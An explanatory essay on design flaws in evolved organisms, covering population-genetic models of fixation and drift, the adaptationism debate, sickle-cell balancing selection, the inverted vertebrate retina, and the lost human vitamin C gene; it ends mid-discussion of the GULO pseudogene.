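# Design flaws in evolved organisms and the claim that natural selection produces optimal designs

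## Natural selection and what it means to lack foresight

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists use it to explain body parts that look engineered, such as the eye or bat sonar. The same process also leaves defects. Humans cannot make vitamin C, though most mammals can, and the largest human sinuses drain from near the top instead of the bottom. Some people infer from parts like the eye that natural selection produces the best possible designs, while others conclude from defects like the sinuses that it is a bad designer. To judge either claim, we need to know how the process works, and in particular what follows from its inability to take the future into account.

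### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the theory of natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the core of the theory as three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970: individuals in a population differ, some kinds of individual survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction.

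Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with long legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which inherit their long legs. The process stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If leg length depended only on what a cub ate, the long-legged wolves would still raise more cubs, but those cubs' legs would be no longer than other cubs' legs.

The heritable differences lie in genes. A mutation is a change in the DNA, often a copying error, that creates a new variant of a gene. Most animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The fitness of a variant is the expected number of offspring of its carriers, relative to others in the same population and environment. Its selection coefficient, written s, is its proportional advantage, or disadvantage if negative. A variant with s = 0.03 gives its carriers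 3 percent more offspring on average. Both numbers depend on the surroundings, so a variant that thickens the coat can have a positive s in a cold valley and a negative s in a warmer one nearby.

According to the encyclopedia, a population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing. For example, if animals with one copy of a variant do better than animals with two copies or none, both versions of the gene stay in the population indefinitely.

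### A population of one hundred

In a hypothetical population of 100 diploid animals, 20 of the 200 copies of a gene are a new variant, A. An animal with one copy of A has 10 percent more offspring than an animal with none, and an animal with two copies has 20 percent more. If the animals mate at random, about one of them carries two copies, 18 carry one and 81 carry none.

Suppose an animal without A passes on two gene copies on average, just enough to replace itself. The 81 animals without A then pass on 162 copies, the 18 with one copy pass on 39.6, half of them A, and the animal with two passes on 2.4, all of them A. That makes 204 copies, of which 22.2 are A, or 10.9 percent. If there is food for only 100 animals in the next generation, the expected number of A copies is 21.8. Repeating the sum gives this:

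| Generation | Expected share of A | Expected copies out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 21.8 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 23.7 |
| 3 | 12.9% | 25.7 |

At this pace A would make up half of the copies after about 24 generations.

A real population would not follow the table, because chance also affects who reproduces. A falling tree may kill a carrier of A, and a parent with one copy passes it to any given offspring only half the time. This random change in how common a variant is is called genetic drift. In the example, drift typically shifts the count by about four copies per generation in either direction, while selection is expected to add fewer than two. So the count in generation 1 comes out below 20 about three times in ten, even though A is strongly beneficial. Larger populations follow the table more closely. In a population of 100,000 with the same starting share, selection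 adds about 1,760 copies in the first generation, while drift typically shifts the count by about 130.

Without further mutation, and unless selection favours a mixture of variants, a variant eventually either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that every copy of the gene in the population is of that type. Drift in real populations is usually stronger than would be expected from the number of individuals, because families differ in size and population size fluctuates. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one.

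### How likely a mutation is to spread, and how long it takes

A new mutation starts as a single copy among 2N, where N is the number of animals. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula for the chance that a variant reaches fixation. Call its current share x and its chance of eventual fixation u(x). In one generation selection moves the share by s·x(1 − x) on average, and drift scatters it with a variance of x(1 − x)/(2N). The chance of eventual fixation, averaged over everything that might happen in the next generation, has to equal the chance now. With M for the average change and V for the variance, that requirement becomes an equation:

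M·u′ + (V/2)·u″ = 0

The ratio 2M/V equals 4Ns whatever the value of x, which makes the equation easy to solve. A variant with share 0 has no chance and a variant with share 1 has already won, so the solution is u(x) = (1 − e^(−4Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)). For a single new copy x is 1/(2N), and the formula becomes

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

As in the example above, one copy of A gives an advantage of s and two copies give 2s. In that population of 100, with s = 0.1, A has an 18 percent chance of fixation when there is a single copy and a 98 percent chance when there are twenty. Nearly all the risk of losing the variant comes at the start, when a few accidents can eliminate every copy.

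For a beneficial mutation in a large population, the formula's denominator is almost exactly 1 and its numerator is close to 2s, so the chance of fixation is about twice the selection coefficient, however large the population. J. B. S. Haldane had found this in 1927. For a neutral mutation, one with no effect on fitness or too small an effect for selection to act on, s goes to zero and the formula gives 1/(2N). With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, the chance of fixation is about 6 percent for the beneficial mutation and one in 200,000 for the neutral one. Selection greatly improves a mutation's chances, but about 94 of every 100 mutations with a 3 percent advantage still vanish. The formula also covers harmful mutations, whose chance of fixation is tiny unless N times s is small.

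Kimura also studied recessive variants, which help only animals with two copies. He confirmed Sewall Wright's earlier approximation of their chance of spreading through the whole population, about 1.1·√(s/2N), where s is now the advantage of having two copies. With the same N and s, that chance is roughly 0.04 percent, less than a hundredth of the earlier 6 percent. Nearly all the first carriers of a recessive variant have one copy and gain nothing from it, and the benefit it would bring everyone once it was common does not help it spread while it is rare.

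A beneficial mutation also takes time to spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly on artificial intelligence, gives the standard estimate of 2 ln(N)/s generations in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Here N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1 + s. To go from one carrier among N to one non-carrier among N, that ratio has to grow by a factor of N², which takes about ln(N²)/s generations. With s = 0.03, that is 768 generations for a population of 100,000 and 875 for a population of 500,000, so population size has little effect. A smaller advantage slows the spread much more, and with s = 0.01 and a million animals it takes 2,763 generations. Neutral variants spread far more slowly. Frozen Evolution's *Effective size of the population* gives Kimura's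 result that the number of generations a neutral variant takes to spread by drift is, on average, four times the effective population size, or 400,000 generations in an idealised population of 100,000.

### What the absence of foresight rules out

Foresight means choosing a change now because of what it will make possible or cause later. Kimura's formula includes the population size and the variant's advantage to its carriers (s), but it has no term for later effects. Two mutations with the same s in the same population therefore have the same chance of fixation, even if one is the first step towards a much better organ and the other leads to no further improvement.

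Because natural selection lacks foresight, it cannot favor a mutation that is harmful now for the sake of a later gain. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, and a second mutation on top of it would raise fitness by 20 percent. An engineer would accept the first change to get the second, but in a population of 100,000 the first mutation has practically no chance of fixation. Drift can carry a slightly harmful variant to fixation in a small population, but the possible later gain doesn't make this more likely. Populations can therefore get stuck on designs that every small change would make worse.

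Selection also cannot preserve an unused part for possible future use. When a gene has no useful function, a mutation that breaks it does not harm its carriers, so broken versions spread by drift like any other neutral variant. If the part uses energy or gets in the way, selection favours losing it.

Third, the lack of foresight rules out planned changes to several interdependent parts at once. Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and a copying error rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. A particular one-letter mutation then appears about once in a hundred generations, and even with a 3 percent advantage it has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population each time. If two particular mutations must appear together in one newborn, and they arise independently, this would happen about once in ten billion generations. In *An Alien God*, on Read the Sequences,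 Yudkowsky applies the point to the human retina, where the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells. Turning the cells round without rerouting the nerves would produce a blind animal, and no single mutation does both.

Organisms acquire interdependent parts one at a time, in an order in which each step gives an advantage. Yudkowsky works through a two-step case. Variant A is useful alone, while variant B gives a 5 percent advantage only to animals that carry A. When only 1 percent of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent, and by the 2s rule its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once every animal carries A, the same mutation has a 10 percent chance of fixation.

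The 0.1 percent figure applies only if A stays at 1 percent. If A is spreading, a B mutation that survives its first few dozen generations meets more and more carriers of A, and its real chance may be several times higher. That remains well below 10 percent, and B can still hardly spread until A is common. Once B is common too, a revised version of A that relies on B can spread. Neither part then works properly without the other, but no animal ever had to carry a part that was useless until the other evolved. Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each such step and several million years for a complex adaptation.

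An engineer can start from the finished design and work backwards. A mason planning a stone arch works out that the stones will need support until the last one is in, and puts up a wooden frame that will be useless afterwards. The mason can build the arch in stages even though it is useless until it is complete. Yudkowsky compares natural selection with a programmer, who can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, make some of them in anticipation of others, and learn from a single test. Engineers can also copy good designs from one another, whereas foxes gain nothing from a new venom that evolves in snakes.

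### From Paley's watch to Jacob's tinkerer

Before Darwin, the obvious explanation for organs that fit a purpose was that somebody had designed them for it. In *On The Teleological Argument*, the opening chapters of his *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley argued that a walker who found a watch on a heath should conclude that it must have had a maker, because its parts work together to tell the time. He argued that the eye must have had a maker too, because it shows the same kind of contrivance as a telescope.

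Paley wrote that a watch need not keep perfect time to show that someone designed it, so an awkwardly placed sinus opening would not have troubled him. Flaws alone do not answer his argument. Answering it required another explanation for the parts that work well. Paley also imagined a watch that produces other watches, and decided that this would only increase one's admiration for the original maker. But his watches make copies like themselves. Darwin added that offspring vary, and that those with useful variations tend to leave more offspring.

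In a passage of his autobiography that the website INTERS reprints as *My Religious Belief*, Darwin wrote that Paley's argument from design had seemed conclusive to him until he discovered natural selection. He no longer thought that the hinge of a shell must have an intelligent maker, as the hinge of a door does. He also expected natural selection to leave imperfections. In *On the Origin of Species* he listed the bee whose sting kills the bee and the fir trees that waste clouds of pollen, and he was surprised that naturalists had not found more such cases.

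In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) quoted that list to argue against the then still popular comparison of natural selection to an engineer. An engineer foresees the product, has materials and tools made for the job, and if competent gets close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Jacob thought natural selection was more like a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, scraps of wood and old cardboard. His best example is the lung, in an account he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger gullet surface absorbed more oxygen, so each enlargement helped the fish that had it in the pool where it lived, and the gullet formed pouches that grew and became lungs.

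Jacob's comparison fails in one respect, because the tinkerer has foresight, if only a vague kind. He collects leftovers because they "might well be of some use", whereas natural selection keeps nothing for its possible future use. The closest parallel in Jacob's lecture is gene duplication. A copying accident leaves an animal with a spare copy of a gene, and because the original still performs its function, mutations can accumulate in the spare. Some spares end up with a new function. But the spare does not survive because of what it might become, and a mutation may well ruin it first. Jacob himself warned that natural selection resembles no human activity, and offered the tinkerer only as the least bad comparison.

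The British zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the idea its best-known name in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He praised Paley for seeing how much needed explaining and kept Paley's image of a watchmaker. In the second chapter, *Good design*, he writes that this watchmaker is blind because natural selection "does not see ahead". He counts an organ as well designed if it has features that a knowledgeable engineer might have built in for some sensible purpose, even if it is not the best design an engineer could conceive.

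### Random mutation and non-random selection

Natural selection has no foresight, but it is not pure chance. Dawkins complains in his preface that most people who attack Darwinism mistake it for pure chance and then easily refute that idea, since nobody believes that chance alone could assemble an eye.

Mutation is random with respect to need, although some stretches of DNA mutate far more often than others. A mutation does not become more likely because it would help the animal, so a cold winter does not cause mutations for thick fur. Darwin illustrated this with a builder who fits together broken pieces of rock to make a house, though nobody supposes that the rock broke into those shapes for the sake of the house. Darwin's son Francis quotes the image in a note to the autobiography.

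Which variants become common depends heavily on how they affect their carriers' survival and reproduction, so evolution as a whole is not random. In the population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage was more than ten thousand times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. Selection also builds on earlier improvements, because each new mutation arises in animals that already have them. Drift does introduce chance into evolution, and it matters most when populations are small or advantages are slight.

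*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a result that can at first look like evolutionary foresight. Lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had to switch repeatedly between two forms, one that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface and one that does not. Each switch required a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. In one of the four populations, after dozens of switches, a lineage emerged in which a seven-letter stretch of DNA near the start of a regulatory gene was prone to duplicate. Adding a copy disabled the gene and removing it restored the gene, so the bacteria could switch forms easily. The mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold. Switches that used this mechanism were associated with a fall in extinctions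 from 26 to 10 percent per switch.

The Max Planck Society's press release, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), presented this as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They still call natural selection a blind process, and their results fit that description. Each mutation spread within its flask because it helped the cells there at the time. The lineages that lasted were those whose earlier mutations happened to make the next switch easy. The bacteria look prepared for later conditions because their ancestors had already faced the same ones, and nothing in the experiment chose a mutation for its later effects.

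The result limits which parts can be called idle. An ability that a lineage needs every few dozen generations is not idle on the timescale of lineages, and selection among lineages can preserve and even improve it. It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because they enforced extinction strictly, and they think such conditions are probably uncommon in nature. Their best candidates for a natural example are disease-causing bacteria, which have to get past the immune system of one host after another and whose genomes contain many switches of the same kind.

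## What "optimal" and "design flaw" can mean

Natural selection can only spread variants that a population already contains, so whether its products count as optimal depends on what one compares them with. It also depends on whose benefit one measures, because a variant can spread even though it harms the animal that carries it.

### Four comparisons

The claim that natural selection has given wolves optimal legs could mean at least four things.

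| Claim | Legs in the comparison | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best physically possible | Any leg that the laws of physics allow, in any material | One better leg, even in carbon fibre |
| Best under stated constraints | Legs that meet a list of conditions, such as growing from a wolf embryo | One better leg that meets the conditions |
| Local optimum | Legs one mutation away from the present ones | One mutation that improves the leg |
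| Best balance among tasks | Legs scored separately for speed, strength and other tasks | A leg that is better at one task and no worse at the rest |

Hardly anyone claims that an evolved leg is the best physically possible, although a few evolved systems come close to a physical limit in one respect. Biologists usually mean that it is the best possible under certain constraints, a claim that has no content until someone lists the constraints. If a wolf has the best leg that a wolf embryo could grow, that leg is also a local optimum, because a wolf embryo could also grow any of the legs one mutation away. But a local optimum may not be the best leg the embryo could grow, because a leg five mutations away may be far better.

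Many designs can each be a best balance between competing demands. A long leg is faster than a short one but breaks more easily, so neither is better in both respects. Which is better overall depends on how much speed and the risk of breakage each affect fitness in a particular environment.

The term "locally optimal" also has a different meaning from the one in the table. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, a trait is locally optimal if it is superior to any alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism. This is a claim about constraints, and it is a much stricter standard than being better than the alternatives one mutation away.

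### Optimal for whom

Natural selection can spread a trait through a population without making the population better off. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs a female lays. Suppose females lay 100 eggs each, and there is only enough food for two young per female to grow up. A mutant that lays 200 eggs among females that lay 100 will have about four surviving young, so the mutation spreads. Once every female carries it, each lays 200 eggs but still has only two surviving young. If the extra young attract a predator, the population may shrink, and selection will still favour the females that lay more.

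A variant can also spread even if it harms its carriers. In house mice, a block of variants called the t haplotype reaches most of a carrier male's offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. It persists even though mice with two copies either die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

High fitness does not imply a good life either. Gould and Lewontin describe mites, flies and beetles that reproduce while still larvae. The young eat their mother from the inside, and a few days later their own young eat them. These animals feed on fungi that are abundant only briefly, and the short generations let them multiply before the food runs out.

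Evolutionary ecologists often assume that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about each individual's fitness. He also separates the direction in which selection pushes a population from where the population ends up. In simple models with one gene, random mating and fixed fitnesses, mean fitness rises until it reaches a maximum. But in 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which selection makes mean fitness fall. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, and a variant that helped a parent can do harm in the child's combination. Mean fitness can also fall when a variant's success depends on how common it is.

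### Sickle-cell anaemia

Even with a single gene, selection may not give everyone the best genotype. Sickle-cell anaemia comes from a one-letter change in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. People with two copies of the sickle variant have red cells that stiffen and block narrow blood vessels, and most die young without treatment. People with one copy have few symptoms and are more resistant to malaria, especially between the ages of 2 and 16 months, according to *Antagonistic pleiotropy as a widespread mechanism*.

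Give people with one copy a fitness of 1. People with two normal copies have a fitness of 1 − s, where s is now the cost of malaria, and people with two sickle copies have 1 − t, where t is the cost of the anaemia. Let q be the share of sickle copies in the population. With random mating, a normal copy is paired with another normal copy with probability 1 − q, so the average fitness of the people it finds itself in is 1 − s(1 − q). For a sickle copy the average is 1 − tq. The sickle variant gains ground as long as tq is smaller than s(1 − q), and it stops when the two are equal:

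q = s/(s + t)

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.8, the sickle variant settles at 11 percent of copies. Of every 1,000 children, about 790 have two normal copies, 198 have one of each and 12 have two sickle copies. Mean fitness is 0.911. Fewer than one child in five has the best genotype, one copy of each, even though the model has no drift and the mutation is already present.

If everyone had one copy of each kind, mean fitness would be 1, but a quarter of their children would have two normal copies and a quarter two sickle copies. Mean fitness in their children would drop to 0.775, below the 0.9 of a population with no sickle copies. Under random mating, no stable share of the variant gives a higher mean fitness than 11 percent. Selection therefore reaches the highest mean fitness that inheritance allows, but about four in five individuals do not have the fittest genotype.

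The example also helps with a theorem that can look like a proof that selection always raises fitness. The geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. For separate generations it reads

ΔW = V/W

Here W is mean fitness, ΔW is its change in one generation, and V is the additive variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from the average effects of single gene copies. The theorem covers only the change that would occur if those average effects stayed the same. That change cannot be negative, because variance cannot be negative. Mean fitness can still fall, because selection often alters the average effects by making variants more or less common, as Birch points out. In the sickle-cell example, a sickle copy is a great advantage while it is rare. At a frequency of 11 percent, it has the same average effect on fitness as a normal copy,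 so V is zero, although individual fitness ranges from 0.2 to 1.

Geneticists can estimate these fitness differences from medical data. *Resistance to malaria in humans* estimates carriers' advantage by multiplying the death rate from malaria by one minus the odds ratio, which compares how common carriers are among malaria patients and among other people. If malaria killed 11 percent of children and carriers had a tenth of the usual odds of severe malaria, the advantage would be about 0.1. *1LocusSim*, which describes a teaching simulator, uses s = 0.15 and treats two copies as lethal, so the variant settles at a frequency of 13 percent.

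The model explains the highest frequencies less well. *On the feasibility of malaria hypothesis* reports that in some African tribes as many as 40 percent of people carry one copy and 4 percent have the disease, which makes the variant's share 24 percent. If two copies were lethal, the formula would need an s of 0.32 to sustain that share, so malaria would have to reduce the fitness of people without the variant by almost a third. Habibzadeh (2024), in *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency*, reports that in an earlier simulation of malaria alone the variant's share levelled off at about 14 percent, and examines whether protection against other diseases could explain the difference. Malaria explains well why the variant persists, but it may not explain how common the variant is in every population.

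A later mutation may solve this problem if it duplicates the gene and puts a normal and a sickle copy side by side on the same chromosome, because parents could then pass on both together. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details before it reaches a final stop that depends on which traits work best. Birch accepts that a population could reach the final stop but says theory alone cannot show that it does, because the right mutations have to occur and the environment has to stay the same for long enough.

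### The dispute over adaptationism

Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection the leading role in explaining organisms. Gould, a palaeontologist, and Lewontin attacked it in a 1979 paper. Its title refers to the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A dome on rounded arches always has such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that the architect might seem to have made the spaces for the mosaics.

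Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into traits and explaining each trait as the best design for some job. In their account, when a trait turns out not to be the best, biologists call it a compromise that makes the whole organism better. This second step allows any defect to pass as part of an optimal design.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples concerns bluebirds. The zoologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and, less often, their own mates, but were much less aggressive the second and third times. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might simply have recognised the dummy, and asked why Barash had not shown it to some males for the first time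 after laying. Another team repeated the work on a related species and saw no attacks on mates. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in that species, and described both results as consistent with evolutionary theory.

Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they wanted biologists to test other explanations too, such as drift or a side effect of selection on another part. They also noted that several solutions can be equally good. Populations of the land snail *Cerion* on windy coasts have white, thick, squat shells, produced by 12 different combinations of growth patterns. It may be pointless to ask why one island's combination is better than another's.

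Queller (1995) called the paper a polemic and a "rhetorical masterpiece", and thought that other biologists had already answered its arguments. Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes these positions:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that selection alone largely predicts how organisms turn out.
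- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is biology's central problem and that selection solves it.
- Methodological adaptationism advises biologists to start by looking for good design, whatever they end up finding.

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. If drift caused 99 percent of molecular changes, Dawkins could answer that the remaining 1 percent built the eye. Godfrey-Smith adds that Dawkins sometimes writes as if selection had shaped far more than that, and that the critics' points about drift and constraints apply when he does. Gardner (2017) similarly distinguishes purposefulness from perfection.

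The claim that natural selection produces optimal designs is part of empirical adaptationism. Design flaws are evidence against that claim but not against explanatory adaptationism, under which selection only has to explain the organs that work.

### How to test an optimality model

An optimality model predicts what a trait would be like if selection had made it as good as possible within certain limits. One of the best-studied examples is how long yellow dungflies mate, which Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020) review in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*. Males look for females around fresh cattle dung. The females usually carry sperm from earlier partners, and the longer a male copulates, the more of it he displaces. Each further minute displaces less sperm than the one before, and he could spend that time looking for another female.

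Let G(x) be the share of the eggs a male fertilises after x minutes of copulation, and T the average time he spends finding and guarding a female. His rate of success is G(x)/(T + x), which is highest when

G′(x) = G(x)/(T + x)

The male should stop when the gain from one more minute has fallen to his average gain per minute over the whole cycle. With measured values, the model predicted 42 minutes, but the flies take about 36.

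Whether that counts as a success depends on how much accuracy one demands. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa* describes the prediction as close to what happens in the field, and the difference may matter little to a fly. With round numbers that give the same prediction, T = 150 minutes and G(x) = 1 − e^(−0.06x), the best time is about 42 minutes, but a male that stops at 36 loses only 0.7 percent of his success rate. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a wide range of behaviour would be almost optimal.

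Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, proposed a stricter test that compares a model including only selection with one that also includes drift or genetic constraints. If the selection-only model predicts the measured values accurately, individuals all fit it equally well, and the fuller model does no better, then selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait. They wanted to repeat this for many traits and count the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an extensive search turned up only four published analyses with the necessary information, far too few to say how often selection reaches an optimum. Godfrey-Smith adds that a model with more factors usually fits better just because it is more flexible, so he would also compare models of similar complexity.

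Critics object that a biologist can rescue any failed model by adding another constraint. Defenders reply that every model must assume some constraints, and that a failed prediction is a good way to find missing ones. According to the encyclopedia, the standard answer to genetic obstacles such as the one in sickle-cell anaemia comes from Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith (1990), who expected new mutations to remove such obstacles in the long run.

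The dungfly work shows when an addition to a model is legitimate. Small males copulate for longer than large ones. A model in which incoming sperm directly pushed out stored sperm predicted this well, except for very small males. Researchers then examined tissue and tracked labelled sperm, and found that sperm first enter a separate chamber, from which the female's movements carry them into storage. A model with this extra step fitted males of all sizes. The evidence for the step was independent of the mating times that the first model had failed to predict. The suggestion that bluebirds differ in how easily they can find a new mate had no such independent support.

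Someone who defends optimality by looking for a missing constraint after every failed prediction may learn a lot about flies, but can't count the final fit as evidence that selection optimises. The fit is evidence for that only if the constraints were fixed before the test.

### What counts as a design flaw

A design flaw is a trait that performs worse, by a stated standard, than a specified alternative that would not cause greater losses elsewhere. By this definition, a local optimum can also be a flaw if the better alternative is several mutations away. The sickle variant shows why losses elsewhere matter. It kills people, but in the example a population without it would lose more people to malaria. Removing the variant is therefore not a better alternative there, though it would be where there is no malaria.

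Showing that a trait is a flaw requires measuring the harm it does and describing an alternative in enough detail to check that it wouldn't cause new harm. If another species has the alternative, then the alternative can work in a living body, though that species will differ in other ways too. The strongest evidence would be a repair that changes only that trait and leaves the organism better off. Such a repair is more feasible for a broken gene, such as the one humans would need to make vitamin C, than for a whole organ.

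### The backward retina

The retina is the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. In all vertebrates, its light receptors lie at the back of the sheet and face away from the light, which passes through several layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres run along the front and leave through a gap in the retina that has no receptors, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses and squid, the receptors face the light and the fibres leave from behind, so there is no gap.

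The blind spot impairs human vision, but only slightly. It lies about 15 degrees to the side of where each eye is looking, and with both eyes open each eye sees what the other misses. The tissue in front of the receptors also scatters light. *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity* reports that mice reduce this problem through an unusual arrangement of DNA in the nuclei of their rods, the receptors for dim light. These nuclei scatter light mostly forwards, which preserves contrast. This is good evidence that scattering matters, but the study compared types of nuclei rather than forward and backward retinas, so it does not show how much a backward retina impairs vision overall.

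Other features further reduce the disadvantage of a backward retina. At the point of sharpest human vision, the nerve cells lie to the side and leave the receptors almost uncovered. Elsewhere, funnel-shaped support cells called Müller cells run through the retina. They bend light more strongly than the surrounding tissue, so they can guide it much as a glass fibre does. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes a three-dimensional computer model of this process, in which each Müller cell leads to one cone (a receptor for colour and detail) and a few rods. The title is too strong, because guiding light through the nerve layers makes a backward retina work better but would be unnecessary in a forward-facing one.

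Mirrors behind the retina are more ambiguous. Many animals have a reflective layer called the tapetum, which makes a cat's eyes shine at night and gives the receptors a second chance to catch light. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) reports that the tapetum appears to have evolved dozens of times in vertebrates, and argues that it compensates for the backward retina. But it would help any eye in dim light, whichever way the retina faced. Its repeated evolution would be stronger evidence of compensation if eyes with forward-facing retinas rarely had one in equally dim places.

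*Is our retina really upside down?* (Baden and Nilsson, 2022) disputes that the backward retina is a flaw, arguing that it has many notable benefits, which evolution might never have exploited if eyes had started the other way round. It may save space, because an eye needs a gap between lens and receptors to focus an image, and a backward retina can put its nerve cells in that gap instead of behind the eye. It may also help with oxygen supply, because receptors use a lot of oxygen and in vertebrates they lie close to a layer rich in blood vessels behind the retina. *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye* finds that a thicker retina gives better vision but is harder to supply with oxygen. Vertebrates repeatedly gained and lost extra ways of supplying it, and the structure of the retina changed in parallel. Anyone who proposes a forward-facing retina should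 therefore explain where its oxygen would come from, although the study doesn't show that it would run short.

How the arrangement arose is a separate question. *Neuroscience needs evolution* calls the arrangement a historical accident with nothing adaptive about it. In early ancestors, the receptors pointed outwards from a flat sheet of nerve tissue, but when the sheet folded into a tube they ended up pointing inwards. These ancestors were almost transparent and barely used vision, so the change did no harm. Later, turning the receptors round would have disrupted the development of everything connected to them.

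Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, looks to the chemistry of vision for clues to a functional reason for the folding. Light cannot reset the used pigment in vertebrate receptors, so cells have to restore it chemically, and much of this happens in the layer behind the receptors. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, explores whether the arrangement was an unavoidable result of how the eye took shape. Even a purely accidental origin would not make it a bad design today. Its present benefits also don't show why it first evolved, and Gould and Lewontin warned against assuming that they do.

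The case for a flaw is therefore strongest for the blind spot, which has a known disadvantage and is absent from the octopus's good eye. This doesn't establish that a vertebrate eye could do without it, because octopus receptors are of a different type and most of the image processing happens outside the octopus retina. Nobody has tested a forward-facing vertebrate retina or specified one in enough detail to assess its disadvantages. Until someone does, the backward retina as a whole is only a possible design flaw.

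### What a designer would have wanted

People often use the retina to argue that no competent designer made the eye. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that such arguments assume what a designer would want. The retina's blind spot counts against a designer only if that designer wanted vertebrates to have no gaps in their vision and had no other aim that mattered more. A designer who wanted all vertebrates to share one body plan might have accepted the gap. The same objection applies to Paley, who could infer a designer from the eye only by assuming that the designer wanted animals to see.

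The definition of a flaw avoids the problem because it requires a stated standard, such as how much of the scene an eye covers, and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The retina can also support common ancestry even if it isn't a flaw, because shared descent explains which animals have which kind. Fish and squid hunt in the same water, but fish have the backward retina found in eagles and humans, while squid have the forward-facing retina found in octopuses.

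## A lost ability: why humans cannot make vitamin C

Mice, lemurs and most other mammals make vitamin C with a gene that humans still carry in broken form. Biologists can therefore compare animals that have the working gene with humans, whereas they have no human eye built the other way round to compare with ours. They agree on which gene broke and roughly when, but not on whether the loss was harmless at the time or an advantage.

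### What vitamin C does and how animals make it

Vitamin C, or ascorbate, assists several enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in the body. Some of these enzymes help build collagen, which holds together skin, gums, blood vessels and bone. A person who runs out of the vitamin makes defective collagen and develops scurvy. The classic symptoms, according to *Neurodevelopmental Changes in the Guinea Pig Brain*, are bleeding gums, easy bruising, poor wound healing and pain in the muscles and bones. The vitamin also neutralises reactive molecules that damage cells, and some enzymes that switch genes on and off need it.

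*The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* (Drouin, Godin and Pagé, 2011) describes the six steps by which animals make vitamin C from a form of glucose. The first two enzymes attach a carrier molecule to the sugar and oxidise it. Two more remove the carrier and turn the product into gulonate. The fifth, gluconolactonase, closes gulonate into a ring-shaped molecule, gulonolactone. The sixth, L-gulonolactone oxidase, is encoded by the gene GULO (GLO in some papers) and oxidises gulonolactone to vitamin C. This last reaction also produces hydrogen peroxide, which can damage cells.

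### What remains of the gene

In mammals, a working GULO gene usually has 12 exons, the stretches of DNA that code for the protein. Drouin and colleagues report that anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans) have lost seven of them, leaving five. *Conservation of a Chromosome 8 Inversion and Exon Mutations* (Mansueto and Good, 2024) identifies six remaining exons. The count depends a little on the method, but about half of the gene is gone. The rest is a pseudogene, a remnant that no longer makes a working product.

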